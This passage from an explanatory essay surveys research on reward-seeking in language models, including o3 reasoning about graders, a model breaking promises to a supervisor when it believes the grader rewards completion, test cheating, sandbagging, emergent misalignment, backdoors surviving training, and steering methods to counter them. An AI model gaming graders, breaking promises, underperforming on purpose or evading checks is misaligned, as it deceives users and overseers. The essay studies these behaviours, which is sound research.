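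The trained model cheated significantly more than it had before. In the comparison condition, which kept the original prompt during training, the same honest solutions made it cheat less. The most likely explanation is that training rewarded the thoughts of cheating in the reasoning that came with the solutions, along with the honest answers. Half of the reasoning mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. In one solution, the model considered building "a simple conditional structure" to get around the wrong test before it settled on the correct code.

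Models can also pass traits to closely related models through data that look innocent, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same solutions. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less. But every model cheated more after this training than after the comparison training, so the effect can't come entirely from a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up. Nobody had yet trained a model on the code without the reasoning, which would be the most informative control.

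Turner, who had suggested the experiment, saw it as a success for his view that training strengthens the thoughts behind an action as well as the action. One reader pointed out that the solutions contained written reasoning, so the training raised the probability of that reasoning directly, as part of the output. The claim that training also strengthens the hidden computation that produced an output goes further. The formula favours any change to the weights that makes the output more likely, and the easiest change may involve a different computation. Turner had already withdrawn an early statement in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward always reinforces the computations that came before it.

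The result shows that a trainer who labels every outcome correctly can still strengthen a way of thinking she would reject, because her labels apply only to the outcome. The robot that waters the fern because the owner will check the soil poses the same problem. The result doesn't show that the model wants reward, since no cheat was ever rewarded in training. The experiment also used supervised training on a small set of examples, and Azarbal and colleagues are almost certain that the mechanism isn't why leading models cheat today.

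### Reasoning about the grader

More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya (2026) examined copies of the model saved during reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. For example, a model playing an employee who reports some figures might reason about which words the scoring program will look for.

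In alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. That share stayed at zero in capability tests, but general reasoning about scoring and oversight became more common in both kinds of test. In one scenario, the model filled in a private survey about the powers it would like to have and then had to send a copy to a safety board. A version of o3 from late in training reasoned that it had to choose its answers for the board "to maximize final reward". Models also began to search their environment for a grading program.

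Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked whether the model was simply reasoning more about everything. In a scenario about falsified logs, metagaming rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. They also reversed the incentive on a test. The model's remarks about being evaluated increased over training when it learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, but not when scoring below the threshold would block it. So the reasoning depended on what was at stake, which a verbal tic would not explain.

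It is harder to say how the reasoning affected the model's actions. In the survey scenario, the model reasoned more and more about what would earn a reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it had started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that they could not tell from the model's reasoning why it took misaligned actions. A sentence about getting a high reward might state the model's goal, describe a step towards some other goal, refer loosely to doing well, or repeat a phrase the model picked up from text about AI.

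They also gave the o3 copies some of the tests from Anthropic's study of production training and found no misaligned answers. The copies had rarely succeeded at cheating during training, so reasoning about reward can evidently increase without the wider misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues observed.

Later safety training had uneven effects. The percentages below are shares of answers before and after it.

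| Scenario | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on a test | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In a third scenario, an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The improvement on falsified logs may mean that the model learned to behave well for good reasons, or that it stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still trying to determine which. Reasoning about oversight is rare in ordinary use; they confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

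### Changing what the model believes about its grader

An experimenter can sometimes find out whether a network acts on hypothesis B or C, even though no record of rewards can change a learner's odds between them. Under B, the robot's behaviour depends on what it thinks the user rewards, so if it came to believe that she had started to reward dry ferns, it would stop watering. Under C, it would keep watering despite that belief. The experimenter therefore needs to change the network's beliefs about rewards and see whether its behaviour changes.

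Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed such a test. They train two copies of a model, each on a different collection of invented documents. In one collection, the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other collection swaps the two preferences. They then put both copies in the same situation, and the difference in behaviour measures how much the model follows the grader.

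Telling the model about the grader in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might not believe the claim or might recognise a test, as some models did. One said that it should choose what users want because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 also treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test, and submitted the code the user preferred. A model can behave this way because it cares about users or because it has guessed what the real grader rewards.

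In the main experiment, a model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest, and can complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late copy of o3 from the same capabilities training, with about 300 trials for each measurement.

| | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
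|---|---|---|---|
| Early copy | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late copy | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy broke its promise about as often after seeing documents that described a grader that rewards completion as it did before seeing any. Documents describing a grader that rewards honesty made it honest nearly all the time. Its honesty therefore depended on what it thought would be rewarded, and this was often explicit in its reasoning.

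Højmark and colleagues tested whether more training had simply made the model more responsive to documents of any kind. They used harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users or developers rose over the training. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the model's preference between them stayed flat or changed comparatively little. So the training had mainly increased the influence of beliefs about the grader. The strength of the trend varied from test to test.

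Højmark and colleagues found a similar result in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights. In the original model, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. In versions that others had trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points. The training that taught these versions to cheat also made them follow graders more, although cheating on tests needn't involve any concern with graders.

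*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes the same trend in a simpler setting, where the model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions as its capabilities training went on. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but the accompanying data showed that a grader rewarded even ones. A late copy of o3 ignored the user's request and satisfied the grader instead. They chose such examples because they were striking, but they also measured how often the behaviour occurred. On tests targeting it, the two o3 copies reasoned about graders in 30–32% of cases and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

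These are the best reasons so far to think that training by reward can produce something like the user-reward hypothesis. The models usually treat a scoring program, not the user, as the authority, and they sometimes follow it against the user's interests. The experiment with two copies is stronger evidence than cheating or talk of reward, because it changes a belief and measures the effect on behaviour. But documents can also have other effects. In the early copy, both collections reduced broken promises well below their original rate, probably because both kept mentioning honesty.

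It is less clear whether the models have a stable motive. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a matter of degree that depends on the situation, so a model may reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but hardly at all in conversation. Their test also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being modified, since both follow the grader's preferences while they are being graded. By Turner's standard, a reward optimiser reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. The test doesn't show this preference, because the model that broke its word in the promise experiment also finished the task.

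Some observers doubt that current models pursue anything so definite. In the discussion around *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptic describes one habit of Anthropic's Claude Opus as an overpowering urge. The sceptic says it is nearly impossible to get Opus to act as it would if it were trying to satisfy the user, or even to fool a poor judge. Such a habit would fit a kludge rather than a definite goal. Another participant replies that the experiment with two copies is more rigorous evidence, and that it shows models adapting to what they believe the grader wants. Both could be right, about different models or about the same model in different tasks.

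A trainer who discovers reward-seeking would normally train against the bad behaviour it causes. Højmark and colleagues warn that this might change only the model's belief about what gets rewarded in that setting. The late copy of o3 would then keep its promises wherever it expected a grader to check for honesty, and the trainer could not tell from its training score that it had learned less than intended.

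## How close do current training methods come to complete feedback?

A trainer who penalises o3 for breaking promises wants to correct its tendency to treat the grader's approval as what matters. In *complete feedback*, Demski asks that trainers be able to give feedback against the user-reward hypothesis itself, the proposition that whatever the user rewards is good, as the fern's owner did with trader T. We can therefore test the methods that developers use on language models by asking whether trainers can give feedback on that proposition or only on behaviour that follows from it.

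A network has no labeled quantity for its credence in that proposition, so the trainer can't adjust it directly. She can change the text the network learns from, the prompts that accompany the answers she reinforces, or the activations, which are the numbers the network computes between reading an input and producing an output.

### Writing the principle down

A developer could put "a reward can be a mistake" into a document and train the model on it. Training then makes each word more probable, given the words before it:

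θ ← θ + α · ∇ log π(next word | earlier words)

Training a model on a document is the REINFORCE update with a reward of 1 for every word in it. The update favours any change to the weights that makes the document's sentences more likely. If one sentence says that an AI discounts mistaken rewards, the model might learn to discount them, or it might just learn that documents about AI contain such sentences, and the trainer can't choose which.

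When the fern's owner told the robot what was good, the robot treated her statement as another observation. A language model doesn't have the robot's division between learning and acting, because the same weights that learn from a document also produce the model's actions. Documents can therefore change what the model does, but the late copy of o3 became honest only because the documents from Højmark and colleagues described a grader that valued honesty. A developer who used only those documents would have seen the model keep its promises and might have concluded that it valued honesty.

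Developers usually combine principles with examples and rewards. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it using a written principle, rewrites it and trains on the new version. In a second stage, a model uses such principles to choose the better of two answers, and these choices supply the reward. Anthropic published a longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in similar ways.

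In the second stage, the principles affect training only through the scores they produce. Suppose one principle is "Do what the user needs, even if the grader would prefer something else." The trainer has written down the right principle but still rewards only behaviour, and a model that cares only about the grader's preference would obey the principle wherever it expected the grader to enforce it.

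A model can also learn to state a principle without acting on it, because it does the two things in different contexts. Training on an essay about root care changes whatever the network uses to write about ferns, but the network may use something else to decide when to water them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* how much a model's conduct can differ between contexts. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also gives harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. They trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, but 25% were misaligned when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings.

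The gap was smaller when the good conversations came after the insecure code. Another GPT-4o model was trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 good conversations. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the general questions, but with the Python prompt it gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often.

Later rewards can work against a written principle. If a coding task rewards cheating, each successful cheat makes cheating more likely, whatever the model has learned to say about it. But rewards that never apply to a behaviour may leave it in place. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the misbehaviour could survive supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. A good principle might last equally well if no later task rewarded breaking it, but Hubinger's team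 did not test this.

### Permitting the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes what a model can infer from a rewarded action. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced it at the same time in separate papers. Suppose a developer has a set of programming solutions that cheat on their tests. She adds an instruction to every training prompt to write code that passes the given test but fails on other inputs. She then trains the model on the unchanged solutions and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

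The twenty days with the fern show why this might help. On three of those days the robot misted the leaves and received a 1, which nearly eliminated hypothesis A, that watered plants are good and the user rewards watering. Suppose the user had said on each of those mornings, "Just make the leaves look fresh today." If A allows her to reward what she has asked for, a reward for misting has a probability of 0.95 under A, B and C. The likelihood ratios are all 1, so A stays at 90% instead of falling to 0.1%.

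B also stays at 5%. The request stops a misleading reward from supporting B, but no number of such days would lower B below 5%. T, however, could push the price of B's claims down to 0.

Networks don't apply Bayes' rule, but Tan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. The prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change how the model behaves in general. Wichers and colleagues sketch the effect as a formula:

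change without the prompt = k × (level that training rewards − level the prompt already produces)

Here k is the share of the change that carries over when the prompt is absent. Suppose a model cheats on 5% of problems, the training data cheat on all of them, and the prompt alone makes the untrained model cheat on 80%. If k is 0.9, training with the prompt raises the model's cheating without it by 0.9 × 20 = 18 points, to 23%. Training without the prompt would raise it to 100%. The formula assumes that training continues until the model fully matches the data. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was close to 1 across 32 measurements, and a little lower where the effects were large.

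The formula implies that the best prompts are those that bring out the bad behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues examined five cases. In four, how strongly a prompt did this correlated with how well it worked, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the untrained model didn't follow the instructions, so they couldn't measure the correlation.

The results were good but sensitive to the wording of the prompt. With two of the four prompts tested, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained entirely on cheating solutions solved more problems correctly than it had before training. All four prompts worked better than training the model normally and telling it at test time to write a general solution. In another task, a small model learned to agree with users' sums. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the flattery it learned, but changing "Behave"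 to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They also added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts in three settings that cause emergent misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. For insecure code, a similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the flaw had no such effect, so the meaning of the prompt matters.

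A trainer could use this method on something close to the user-reward hypothesis. In one of their prompts, Wichers and colleagues told the model that it was being judged on whether its code passed the test, and that it should make sure the code passed even if the solution wasn't general. They made passing the test what counts for that one task, hoping that the model wouldn't learn to treat it as what counts everywhere. This addresses the hypothesis more directly than penalizing cheating does, but the trainer still can't mark the general claim as false.

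She also needs to know what the model associates with the trait she describes. In Wichers and colleagues' small test, a prompt asking for brevity kept a model from learning to be brief but let it learn to be playful. When the training data demonstrated playfulness and empathy, a prompt asking for playfulness blocked both, because playful answers already tended to be empathetic. A prompt that permits pleasing the grader could similarly weaken what the model learns about helping the user.

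### When the prompt comes back

Wichers and colleagues found that two of six inoculated models were more willing to misbehave on request than models trained without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that teaches it to adopt Hitler's persona when a question asks for a certain answer format, and inoculated it with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models never or almost never gave Hitler as their name, even in that format. With the inoculation prompt, they gave his name almost every time, compared with 31% for models that had no inoculation. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back at a substantial rate.

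In Demski's market, betting on the negation of a claim moves the claim's price the other way, but here the opposite instruction triggered the same behaviour. The models had evidently learned, at least in part, to respond to a cue in the wording. The effect varied a lot between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt the persona returned only when the wording was very similar.

These models learned from answers they hadn't written, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, which should need less explaining away. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers that it had produced under the inoculation prompt. When the prompt was repeated at test time, 11.6% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. The opposite prompt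 had no effect. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misaligned answers under the repeated prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included reasoning that explained the wrong answers. Anthropic's November 2025 study, which used inoculation in actual reinforcement learning, reported 75–90% less misalignment when the prompt was absent.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the triggers by adding the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. The clean examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or instructions to do the opposite, so the model sees good behaviour under many other wordings. A trainer can do this only if she can tell which examples are clean, and she often can't when the rewards are for misted ferns.

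Later reward training can undo inoculation, as the formula implies. If the same faulty rewards arrive without the prompt, the model moves to whatever level of cheating they favour, so the prompt has to accompany every task where bad behaviour might earn a reward. Even then, preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest the protection may weaken with more training steps, perhaps because training overrides the model's first understanding of the prompt.

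Azarbal and colleagues, who had produced a cheating model by training on correct answers, developed a related method called recontextualization. They have a model answer under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train it as if the prompt had permitted misbehaviour. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this teaches models to resist misbehaviour even when their instructions allow it. It could therefore make a bad tendency weaker than it was before training, which ordinary inoculation isn't designed to do. But the trainer again chooses which behaviour to reinforce in which context.

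### Steering the activations

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, let a trainer intervene directly on a network's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts with only a plain-language description of a trait. To find a vector for "evil", the trainer has the model answer the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one. Another model checks that the two sets of answers differ in the intended way. The vector, e, is the average activation at a chosen layer for the evil answers minus the average for the helpful ones.

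Subtracting e while the model is in use makes it behave less like the evil persona. To prevent the trait from developing, Chen and colleagues add the vector during training instead:

h ← h + α · e

where h is the activation and α here sets the strength of the steering. Suppose a network mists with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s), where this e is the usual constant 2.718…, and s is −2, so it mists 12% of the time. With a step size of 1, an example of misting raises s by 1 minus the current probability. That takes s to −1.12 and the probability to 25%. Now suppose the vector adds 4 to s during training. The network already mists 88% of the time, so the example raises s by only 0.12. When the trainer removes the vector, the network mists 13% of the time. The vector does the work of an inoculation prompt without depending on how the model reads a sentence.

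Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested several such defences in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. The first two columns of figures below come from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on harmful medical advice. The last column comes from a smaller model that was trained on school mathematics with reinforcement learning and started at 66.3% accuracy.

| Defence during training | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, medical questions | Mathematics accuracy |
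|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 90.7% |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.8% | 52.5% | 91.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.2% | 29.7% | 38.3% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% | 87.7% |

Across four datasets, the persona vector reduced emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average. But it interfered with learning the narrow task in three of the four, and it worked very badly in reinforcement learning, where accuracy stayed at 66.0% even at a fifth of the strength. A likely reason is that supervised training supplies the answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to find good answers itself while the vector distorts its processing. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to correct what models learn from rewards. Kaczér and colleagues preferred the simpler remedy of adding 5% of carefully selected ordinary examples to the training data. These examples, which are feedback on behaviour,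 cut misalignment by 94.3%.

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a direction where preventive steering adds one. Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced it in 2025. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents an unwanted concept, each activation during training becomes

h ← h − (h · v) v

For example, if v is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Later layers receive nothing along that direction, so the network can't use it to fit the training data. After training, the developer stops removing that component. Casademunt and colleagues reported that this reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold without reducing performance on the training task. They first had to break the activations into separate directions and work out which ones represented the unwanted concepts.

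### Finding the hypothesis in the network

If a network had a direction for "whatever the grader rewards is good", removing it would come closer to inserting T than any document or prompt does. None of these experiments tested for one. A trainer could try the persona-vector recipe, with one prompt telling the model to care only about the grader's approval and another telling it to care about the user's needs. But on most questions both prompts would produce the same good answer, so the judging model couldn't detect whether the prompts had worked. The trainer would need cases in which the grader and the user want different things and the model believes that they do. Højmark and colleagues' invented documents could help create such cases.

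The vector might still mix knowledge with values. A model that cares about the grader also thinks about the grader, so the difference between the two sets of activations could mostly encode facts about what the grader prefers. Removing the vector would then make the model worse at predicting rewards without changing what it regards as good. T avoided this problem because the market priced claims about what is good separately from forecasts of rewards.

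Once training with the vector or the projection ends, later rewards can push the weights back. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test this for persona vectors, but they cite a finding that misalignment spread again after a small amount of training without the KL penalty, which holds a model close to a trusted original. The commenter on Demski's post expected training to undo edits that work against it. A correction that stopped the network from misting would be such an edit, because the network would get less reward on days when only misting is rewarded.

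A trainer could check the direction again after each round of training, provided it still represented the same thing. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives some reason to think it could. After a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on risky financial advice, 40.7% of its answers were misaligned. Steering along an honesty direction found before that training reduced this to between 20.8% and 24.2%, and raised honesty on a separate test above its original level. So the direction still worked after supervised training on bad advice, though steering along it removed only part of the misalignment. Reward training that used the direction as a check would be a harder test, because the model could learn to evade the check, as the learner in Uesato and colleagues' experiment did with its tampering detector.
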